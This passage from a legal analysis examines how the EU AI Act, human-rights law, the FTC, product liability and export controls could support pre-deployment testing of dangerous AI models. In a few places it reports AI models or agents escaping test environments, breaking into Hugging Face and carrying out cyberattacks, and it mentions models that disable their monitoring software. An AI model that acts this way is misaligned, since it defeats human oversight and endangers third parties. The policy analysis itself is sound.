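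These further duties depend on "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two US bills. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) notes that the Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament or the Council can block such a change. Unlike the regulator in the US House bill, the Commission could lower its threshold as well as raise it.

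Hacker and colleagues argue that advances in reinforcement learning and computing efficiency have already made the threshold a doubtful guide. They also object to the comparison with the most advanced models, because an older model could lose its classification as better ones come out, despite being as dangerous as before. But a threshold gives companies and regulators a quick answer, and it would be hard to test every model in detail to decide which ones need such testing.

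The chapter on models also has no equivalent of the conformity assessment, which the maker of a hiring tool will have to complete before selling it. The developer of a model that could help someone make a pathogen must notify the Commission and manage the risks, but can then release the model without a certificate or prior approval. The test rule would therefore add to the act's requirements even for models that companies sell openly, not just those they use internally.

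### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the businesses that build on a model.

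Hacker and colleagues conclude, somewhat reluctantly, that "specific" must refer to the level of risk. If the whole category of risk had to be new, hardly anything would qualify, because older models can also give some help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. On their reading, help with biological weapons counts if the most advanced models give an attacker significantly more of it than weaker models do. Mass discrimination may not count, because weaker models can cause just as much of it.

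They also criticise the reference to the Union market. They suggest that it may stem from the act's legal base in Article 114 and its roots in product safety, and that if it means commercial effects, it fits badly with harm to democracy, equal treatment or the environment. They prefer a broader reading in which the Union market is a space that law creates and regulates, with fundamental rights among its foundations. But they concede that the wording requires an impact on the market separate from the harm itself.

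Article 114 probably did not require this phrase. Hacker and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the same legal base. That Act requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks, including those to elections, fundamental rights and public health, whether or not those risks affect the market. The second tobacco case shows that a law has to improve the market as a whole, but not every situation it covers needs a link to trade. The phrase therefore looks like a drafting choice, perhaps a cautious one, and lawmakers could probably delete it without a new legal base.

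How much the market-impact requirement excludes depends on the harm. Damage to public security or society can cause that impact, so a provider cannot dismiss a risk just because its first victims are people and not businesses. An engineered pandemic would close borders, factories and shops, which would satisfy even the narrowest commercial reading. A cyberattack that shut down Europe's payment systems would also satisfy it. The definition includes reasonably foreseeable harm, so the Commission's AI Office does not have to wait for harm to occur.

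A model might help a political party deceive voters and steal an election in one small member state without disrupting trade. This would surely harm "society as a whole", but on the narrow reading it might not be a systemic risk unless the model's wide reach itself had the required impact on the market. The narrow reading would give those words little effect except where social harm also cost money, which is a good reason to prefer the broader reading. Geography could also matter. An attack on a power grid in South America might kill thousands of people with little effect on the Union market, and even the broader reading does not obviously cover it.

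The criticism that the phrase is too narrow therefore has limited force for catastrophic risks. It is stronger for discrimination, false information and environmental damage, where the market impact is diffuse and the word "specific" already causes difficulty.

The reference to the Union market in Article 3(65)'s definition of systemic risk could also affect which models have the extra duties. On a plain reading of Article 51, a model has these duties if it has high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues argue that it must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it, because otherwise a model with near-perfect safeguards would count as systemically risky just for being advanced. If they are right, a provider could try to escape the duties by denying that its model would affect the Union market.

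### The Code of Practice and who decides which risks matter

Carey argues that the act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models will do. In finance, the term usually describes failures that spread from one institution to another, and regulators have past crises to study. The risks from general-purpose models also come from their interaction with the rest of society, and many are still speculative. Carey objects that the act turns this uncertainty into a legal category and leaves providers to decide much of what the category covers.

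The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, reduces this freedom for the companies that sign it. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that those will get much attention unless they are listed. The drafters included harmful manipulation, which suggests that they did not require proof of commercial loss.

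Many of the Code's commitments concern how a company runs itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a commitment under which providers must decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks systemic risks. They must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. Nobody could verify any of this by examining the model, so overseeing these commitments is closer to supervising a bank or a nuclear plant than to testing a product such as a kettle.

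The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council state that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity, although Hacker and colleagues write that signatories who follow the Code benefit from one. Providers may still show compliance by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act. A provider that rejects the Code therefore has to show compliance in some other way, and it could argue in court that loss of control, for example, does not meet the definition in Article 3(65).

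Carey is right that this is an uncertain basis for regulation, but a precise list in the act would have been hard to keep current. Lawmakers finished the act in 2024, so a fixed list would have reflected what they worried about then. Experts can revise a code much faster than the EU can amend a law. The drawback of using a code is that the risks most important for safety are named only in the code, which binds only its signatories, and fairly loosely.

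### Enforcement since August 2026

The Omnibus did not change the definition of systemic risk, the computing threshold, the duties of model providers or the Commission's powers over them. Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and require measures to reduce risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. 高 reports that it can also require a provider to withdraw a model from the market. These powers partly address Carey's worry about providers defining their own risks, since the AI Office can now check their judgments.

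The European Commission describes informal technical dialogues with companies as its first tool of choice, but it has also used formal powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

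Resources may limit the AI Office more than law does. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the office's enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

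Carey also identifies a blind spot in the act's division between models and systems. The act recognises systemic risk in the model, but people usually encounter the model through a system, such as an app, and few duties apply to a system unless it falls into a high-risk category. The Omnibus helps a little by making the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, so one office can investigate both. But it does not create new systemic-risk duties for systems, and a national authority normally supervises a system that an unrelated company has built on the model.

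The AI Office's powers also differ between these systems and models. When it investigates one of these systems, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The act's provisions on models let it demand documents and technical access, including access to source code, but don't let it enter premises. If a developer sold both a hiring tool and the model underneath it, officials could enter its European office to inspect the tool's records but would have to request the model's.

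## Powers based on fundamental rights

The EU's power to pass most of the AI Act does not come from fundamental rights, although the act refers to them often. Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, argues that rights work in the act as legal thresholds and as triggers for procedures. For example, the act's definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a company may have to report unlawful discrimination as it would report an injury. Pavlidis describes the act's contents fairly, but lawmakers who wanted to regulate AI only to protect rights would have few treaty articles to rely on.

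### Why the EU Charter creates no powers

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union protects rights such as life, privacy and equal treatment. It binds the EU's institutions in all their work, and the member states when they implement EU law. But it does not create "any new power or task for the Union" (Article 51(2)). *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* (Gill-Pedro, 2025) adds that the treaties' list of EU powers does not mention the protection of fundamental rights.

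The EU could not cite the Charter's right to life as its authority for a law against AI-assisted bioweapons. It would need another legal basis, such as Article 114. The Charter would still apply to that law, and the Court of Justice could annul provisions that violated people's rights.

This limit is older than the Charter. In 1996 the CJEU advised that the European Community, the EU's forerunner, could not join the European Convention on Human Rights, because no treaty provision gave it a general power to make rules on human rights. Member states later amended the treaties so that the EU could join, though it still has not.

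A few treaty articles protect particular rights. Article 19 TFEU lets the EU act against discrimination based on sex, race, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. A law on biased hiring software might rest on this article, but every government in the Council would have to agree. Laws on personal data under Article 16 TFEU need only a qualified majority.

### What Article 16 supports

Article 16 allows the EU to make rules that protect people when others process their personal data, meaning information about identifiable individuals. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is based on this article. In the AI Act, the article is the legal basis for only a few limits on policing.

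Police may not use real-time facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Pavlidis explains that even then they must assess whether the use is proportionate, complete a rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database. If they search recorded footage, they generally have to request authorisation from a court or similar authority within 48 hours. They may not use software that infers someone's religion or politics from biometric data, except for some sorting of lawfully acquired data. They also may not rely solely on a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will offend.

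All these rules control what police do with information about a person. The act's other rules could not be based on Article 16 because many of them have nothing to do with personal data. Software that balances a power grid may process no personal data, yet the act requires it to be accurate and secure. A hiring tool is a closer case because it processes applicants' data, and the GDPR already restricts fully automated decisions about people. But the CE mark and the conformity assessment serve a market purpose. The Council's lawyers made much the same distinction in 2022.

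A power over personal data can still stop an AI product. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. OpenAI restored it after adding privacy notices, age checks and ways to object to the use of personal data in training. These changes did not reduce the model's ability to help with a cyberattack. Similarly, Article 16 would not support the test rule, because the danger of a model that can design a pathogen does not depend on whose data it processes.

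### Rights assessments under Article 27

The AI Act's most explicit duty on fundamental rights falls on deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. Article 27 requires some of them to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. They must describe how, when and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people might suffer, and what human oversight and remedies are planned. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority. Like the other rules for listed high-risk uses, the duty applies from December 2027.

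The European Parliament wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to assess its impact on fundamental rights. In negotiations with the Council, lawmakers narrowed the duty to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They also exempted systems used in critical infrastructure, where a failure might kill many people at once. The assessment is much better suited to decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan or a school place, than to disasters.

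Gill-Pedro argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum. The act's duties on providers are both a minimum and a maximum, so a member state cannot make the seller of a certified hiring tool pass an extra national rights test. But the act does not oblige a public authority to use the tool, so the authority may examine it as thoroughly as it likes and then refuse it. Gill-Pedro gives the example of a council considering an AI spam filter, for which the act requires no assessment. If the council worries that the filter will hide emails from people who are suicidal or mentally ill, it may still assess that risk.

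Recital 1 poses a difficulty because it prevents member states from restricting the *use* of AI systems as well as their sale. Gill-Pedro answers with an analogy to *Keck*, a 1993 judgment about a French ban on reselling goods at a loss. The CJEU held that rules on how shops sell things generally fall outside the law on free movement of goods if they affect domestic and imported products equally. Gill-Pedro argues that an authority's decision not to use a product resembles such a rule, so the product's maker cannot challenge the decision under EU law.

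This argument is convincing for a single authority, because the authority is only a customer deciding not to buy. It is weaker for a national law ordering every public body to reject a certified product, because that looks like the restriction on use that Recital 1 forbids. Gill-Pedro accepts that the argument does not cover complete bans and may fail if authorities coordinate their decisions in a way that divides the market. No court has ruled on this. Even if Gill-Pedro is right, Article 27 gives member states influence over AI only as users. A hospital, for example, can refuse a model it distrusts but cannot make the developer test the model before running it on the company's own computers.

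### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) is based directly on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the three values in its full title, and needs no market purpose. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The convention binds the states that ratify it, and the EU, but does not bind companies directly.

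Each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private companies acting for them. For other companies, a party only has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can do this by applying the treaty's principles or by taking other measures, and must declare which it has chosen. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises this duty as vague, given how much AI private companies develop and use. Two parties could both comply even if one regulated its AI companies closely and the other barely regulated them.

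The treaty requires parties to adopt measures for managing AI risks, including, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use. They must also consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban. The testing provision resembles the test rule, but the treaty does not require an independent tester or forbid the use of a system that fails. A party could still adopt the test rule, since the treaty allows stronger protection than it requires.

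The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The security provision is written on the understanding that these activities will respect international human rights law, so Opinio Juris slightly overstates its scope in calling it a blanket exemption. But the provision adds no new duties for intelligence agencies.

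The exclusion for research is narrower. It covers systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty could therefore apply to a developer running a dangerous model internally if the model's escape during testing might kill people. The exclusion may also not apply if the developer's own staff use the model, since that may count as making it available.

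The EU joined the treaty using its power to regulate the internal market. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) gave Article 114 as the substantive legal base because the treaty overlapped so heavily with the AI Act. For the same reason, the Commission argued that the EU should join without its member states. In its declaration on private companies, the EU promises to apply the treaty's principles through the AI Act to those "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems. The treaty has therefore given the EU a new international obligation without expanding its power to regulate.

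In the United States, a treaty can extend Congress's power to legislate. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, although lower courts had struck down an earlier bird-protection law passed without a treaty. The US has signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty but has not ratified it.

In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. If EU member states do not ratify, those three will have to come from countries such as the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The treaty was not in force at the start of December 2026, and because of its waiting period, even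 a fifth ratification that month could not bring it into force before April 2027.

### Whether the right to life requires states to regulate AI

The European Convention on Human Rights is already in force in all 46 Council of Europe states. Article 2 protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights interprets it as requiring states to refrain from killing people and to protect them from dangerous activities.

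The leading case is *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. In April 1993, a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby slum houses and killed 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. Experts had warned the authorities of this danger about two years earlier. Under the judgment, states must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, whether public or private, and make those responsible take practical steps to protect people. States must also inform the public about the risks and investigate deaths properly.

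A government could meet these requirements for advanced AI with a rule much like the test rule. If its own experts warned it that a company's model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and it did nothing, the families of the eventual victims would have a strong case. But Öneryıldız sued after the explosion, over a danger that officials knew about and that threatened identifiable households. Before an AI disaster, nobody can say whom it will kill, and experts disagree about how likely it is. The Court also gives states considerable choice of means and does not impose impossible or disproportionate burdens on them.

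*KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024) extended states' duties to climate change, a more diffuse danger. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about it, and the Court agreed by sixteen votes to one. It held that states need a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality, intermediate targets and a way of quantifying how much they can still emit. Switzerland had not set a national carbon budget and had missed an earlier emissions target. The Court based its decision on the right to respect for private and family life, and did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life.

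The climate judgment helps an AI claimant because it covers future and irreversible harm and allowed an association to sue even though the individual women did not qualify as victims. However, the Court relied on decades of climate science and on targets that governments had accepted under international agreements. No comparable consensus or target exists for AI catastrophes. The Court also stressed how unusual climate change is and declined to simply apply its older environmental case law, so it might be equally reluctant to apply its climate case law to AI.

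These cases therefore support a duty to have some serious system for controlling known AI dangers, but probably not a duty to adopt the test rule in particular. They also do not fill gaps in competence. A ruling against the UK would put pressure on Parliament to use a power it already has, but would not give any UK regulator new powers. The EU is not a party to the Convention, so a claimant would have to sue its member states, and the AI Act limits their freedom to pass stricter AI rules.

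### When rights limit AI regulation

The Charter also protects companies' freedom to conduct a business, and Gill-Pedro expects providers to rely on this freedom if a national authority takes a certified AI system off the market. The authority would have to show that its action was necessary and proportionate, even if it acted to protect other people's rights.

In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech could be a greater obstacle. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines two policies: licensing the training and release of AI models, and classifying dangerous AI research as secret. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and text that people produce with a model, which is their own speech. They think it probably does not protect a model's weights, the numbers that determine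 its behaviour, because these are instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of this, and Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to plan for strong protection.

Classifying research would be the harder policy to defend. An order not to publish is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. When the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, it lost because it could not justify the restraint. Mark and Scher interpret that case as requiring that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a district court stopped a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher note that the government had direct evidence of what such bombs could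 do, and doubt that speculative AI risks would be enough to justify a restraint.

Licensing has better prospects because the government approves models through a regular procedure instead of simply forbidding speech. If the First Amendment applies, the scheme would normally need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Much would also depend on whether judges saw a safety test as regulating what a model says or what it does. A test of whether a model disables its monitoring software looks like regulation of conduct. But a court might treat a test of whether a model will write instructions for a bioweapon as regulation of content, and the government would then have to show that the test was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

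Mark and Scher think the government could do so for bioweapons. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government prohibit legal training for designated terrorist groups without proof that they were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher are less sure about loss of control, which some judges might find too abstract. The government has somewhat better evidence now than when they wrote, because OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in 2026, though a break-in is far from a catastrophe.

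The test rule covers internal use, which is a problem under the EU's market power but may make the rule easier to defend under the First Amendment. A ban on releasing a model stops the public from using it to speak and from reading what it produces. A ban on running the model inside the company affects far fewer speakers and listeners, and the developer could still publish its algorithms and argue about the results. University researchers would have a better objection, because courts strongly protect academic work. The testers would also need to decide promptly. If they took a year to examine each model, a developer could argue that the delay was itself an unconstitutional restraint.

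## Powers based on consumer protection and trade

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. The Commerce Department, which like the FTC has no general power over AI safety, had used export-control law in June to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

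Consumer protection law usually requires a trader, a consumer and a fault in what the trader said, did or sold. EU law on unfair commercial practices defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade or profession, so a school that bought useless AI software would not qualify. US law defines consumers more loosely.

### Deceptive and unfair practices under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the FTC Act, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". It also prohibits unfair methods of competition, which matter less here. The FTC can enforce the section against most businesses, but not against banks, airlines or common carriers such as telephone companies. Its power over corporations generally covers only those that operate for profit, so a university that trained a dangerous model would probably fall outside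 that power.

A practice is deceptive if it involves a claim or omission that matters to customers and is "likely to mislead customers acting reasonably under the circumstances" (Free Press, 2026). The FTC does not have to find anyone who was misled. TechFreedom (2026) lists four recent cases about false claims for AI products, against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv and Workado. The FTC (2026) has since finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000 over claims about an AI marketing service.

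Evolv sold AI-based scanners that it said would detect weapons at school entrances. According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, someone carried a seven-inch knife past one of the scanners and stabbed a student. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but it provided nothing for the injured student, who was not a customer.

A model's mistakes are not deceptive in themselves. In July 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on companies that secretly distort their models' answers for ideological reasons. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) notes that the proposal treats "hallucinations", or invented answers, differently because they come from the technology's limits, not a design decision.

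Unfairness does not require a false claim, but its test is stricter. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. Consumers must be unable to reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. The FTC may consider public policy as evidence but not as the main basis for its decision, so it cannot declare a practice unfair mainly because the practice conflicts with the government's AI policy.

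A company's practice can be unfair even if the people it injures are not customers. Neovi, a US company, ran a website that let anyone create a cheque by typing in a bank account number. Neovi did little to check who owned the account, and fraudsters used the site to take money from other people's accounts. In 2010 a federal appeals court held Neovi responsible for an unfair practice, although criminals had written the cheques and the victims had never used the website. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that sells criminals a model with weak safeguards.

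The FTC can also act against a company's own use of AI. In 2023 it alleged that Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition that wrongly identified shoppers as thieves. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for security for five years. But the people harmed were consumers in the ordinary sense, because they had gone into a shop.

It is less clear whether "consumers" includes everyone. The victims in *Neovi* were bank customers who lost money, which is a familiar consumer injury. A person who catches an engineered virus on a train has suffered a much worse injury, but not as a buyer or user of anything. The FTC could argue that everybody is a consumer and that the statute does not mention a purchase. A company would answer that Congress would have written "people" if it had meant to include everyone.

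### When a company promises that its model is safe

Suppose a company advertises that its model will not help anyone write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A criminal subscribes, gets around the safeguards with a simple trick and uses the resulting ransomware to shut down a hospital's computers. Surgeries are delayed and two patients die. Neither the hospital nor the patients had used the model.

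The FTC would probably start with the false promise. It presumes that express advertising claims matter to customers, which weakens any objection that the company's customers use the model to write emails and don't care whether it also helps criminals. The FTC could order the company to stop making the claim and to have evidence for any future claims about safety. In cases about poor data security, it has often also required regular assessments by outsiders, sometimes for twenty years. A similar order could require this one company to have its model tested independently.

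An unfairness case would address the patients' injuries more directly. The patients could not have avoided the harm, but the FTC would also have to show that the model's benefits did not outweigh it. If millions of people use the model and one criminal misused it, the FTC would do better to challenge the weak safeguards than the sale of the model, because stronger safeguards might have prevented the attack while preserving nearly all the benefits.

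The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. It can seek penalties when a company breaks an FTC order or knowingly breaks an FTC rule. Inflation adjustments have raised the statutory maximum from $10,000 to more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The agency can also seek penalties from other companies that knowingly repeat a practice it has condemned in a contested case, but most companies settle, and settlements do not count. An order against the company in the example would therefore put little legal pressure on its competitors.

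The FTC could not compensate the hospital or the families merely because the company had misled its subscribers, so they would have to sue. A more candid company might also avoid the deception case. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that perfect resistance to such tricks does not appear possible today and that the company said so when it released the model. A customer who read that warning could hardly claim to have been promised perfect safety, but the warning does not protect a hospital that somebody else attacks. The FTC would then have to rely on unfairness.

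On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each, Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop*. The demands cover the companies' promises, including privacy policies and marketing materials, as well as their safeguards and security incidents. In an earlier investigation of OpenAI, the FTC also asked for every advertisement about what the company's products could do, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. The FTC can also demand information without suspecting a violation, as it did in 2025 when it ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children. Even if the agency never wins a case about a cyberattack, it may learn a good deal about how the companies test their models.

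State attorneys general have consumer protection powers of their own. International Business Times' *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children* (2026) reports that at least eight states have taken part in a group of lawsuits against OpenAI. Most allegations concern users, for example that ChatGPT encouraged suicidal behaviour, but the states also accuse OpenAI of failing to control systems capable of unauthorised cyberattacks. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails. That request is fairly close to the test rule, but an order would bind only OpenAI, and Florida would first have to prove its case.

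Congress can also give the FTC more specific powers to protect people who have bought nothing. The FTC (2026) told senators that the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove certain sexual images within 48 hours if a victim asks. The victim does not have to be the platform's customer. Congress could write a similar law for people harmed by an AI model, so any gap in the FTC's section 5 powers remains because Congress has not used its own power to fill it.

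### Software and product safety law

The US Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 protects bystanders more clearly than section 5 does. Its main test for recalls is whether a defective product creates a substantial risk of injury to the public, which includes a neighbour whose house catches fire because of somebody else's heater. "Injury" means death, physical injury or illness, so it excludes stolen savings and lost jobs.

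A model may not be a consumer product, which the act defines as an "article, or component part thereof" made for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or otherwise. Software inside a physical product can make it unsafe. In 2014 Nest recalled 440,000 smoke alarms because a feature that let people silence them by waving could delay a real alarm, and it fixed them with a software update. But "article" suggests a physical object, and it is unsettled whether the act covers software that people download or use through a website. Even if it does, a model sold only to businesses would probably fall outside the definition.

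The act already contains something like the test rule. If a federal children's safety rule applies to a children's product, such as a painted toy, the maker must have samples tested by an accredited outside laboratory before selling it. However, the duty depends on distribution in commerce, so a toymaker can use an untested prototype in its own workshop.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which also rests on Article 114, explicitly treats software as a product for compensation claims, whether it comes on a device or through the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

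Any person who suffers a covered injury can claim, including someone who never bought or used the product. They must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely. A manufacturer also cannot escape liability merely because somebody else's act contributed to the damage, which would help the families in the ransomware example. The families would still need to persuade a court that a model with such weak safeguards was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

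The hospital itself could not claim, because only natural persons can. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and loss of private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would need another law. Manufacturers may have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could make claims about loss of control harder to win, since developers often say that nobody fully understands how their models work.

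This directive might cover internal deployment. A manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. But the directive defines putting into service as first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that uses its own model to do paid research might meet that definition. Even then, victims could sue only after an injury, and the directive gives no regulator the power to stop a model beforehand. The prospect of damages may encourage care, but no developer could afford to compensate everyone harmed by a pandemic.

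### Export controls in the EU and the US

Export-control law applies when someone transfers a sensitive item, or knowledge about it, to another country or to certain foreigners, whether or not a customer was misled or a product was defective.

In the EU this power comes from Article 207 TFEU, which covers trade with countries outside the EU. The Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 is based on this article and controls goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. A company needs a licence from a national authority to send a listed item out of the EU. Emailing a controlled design to a colleague in Brazil counts as an export, as does putting it on a server for that colleague to download.

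When the EU updated its export control list in November 2025, it added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, but not AI model weights. National authorities can still require a licence for an unlisted item if they tell the exporter that it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or, in some countries, to military uses. Technical assistance, such as training or advice, can need a licence for similar reasons. An engineer who helps a foreign weapons programme adapt a model could therefore need a licence even if the model is unlisted.

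These rules can have security as their stated purpose. In *Werner* (1995), Germany had refused to let a company send an industrial furnace to Libya. The Court of Justice held that a restriction on exports was still trade policy even though its aims concerned foreign affairs and security. Unlike an Article 114 law, such a measure needs no internal-market purpose, but in later cases the Court has required a specific link to trade with countries outside the EU. Under Article 207(6), the power also does not change how competences are divided between the EU and its member states. The EU therefore could not use Article 207 to tell a laboratory in Lyon how to test a model that it uses only in Lyon.

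The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 rests on Congress's power over commerce with foreign nations, and its stated aims are also national security and foreign policy. It authorises controls on exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing system. Americans may also need a licence to give certain help to foreign weapons or military-intelligence programmes, even if no American product is involved.

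Advanced chips have been the main AI target of US export controls. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences to export the most powerful ones to China. In January 2026 it replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some of these chips, such as Nvidia's H200. Chips suit export control well because they are physical goods that customs officers can inspect and count.

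Weights are harder to stop at a border because they are files. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. The difference matters because a later administration could revive an unenforced rule faster than it could write a new one. In either case, the administration chose not to use a power that few people doubt the Commerce Department has, since sending weights abroad is a transfer of technology in a fairly ordinary sense.

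### The order against Anthropic

US law also recognises "deemed exports". If a company in Texas gives controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India, unless the engineer is a permanent resident of the US or has similar protection. Controls under the EU regulation depend mainly on where people live and where the technology goes, and the regulation has no general equivalent to the deemed export rule.

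On 12 June 2026 Commerce applied this idea to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It sent the company an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation, according to Lawfare. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China. This one required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use the models. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The head of BIS later told Congress that the order had not needed review by other agencies (S&P Global, 2026).

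Mayer Brown doubts that existing law supported the order. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. One of the regulations Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown also points to a bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, as a sign that BIS needed a new power to control remote use. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because Congress sometimes passes laws just to remove doubt.

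The government's best argument concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. A foreign laboratory could obtain much of a model's ability this way without seeing its weights. Harvard Law Review replies that export rules treat ordinary software differently. The rules on deemed exports exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This reply seems right about the current regulations, but it does not show that Congress lacks the power to control remote access or that controlling it would be unwise.

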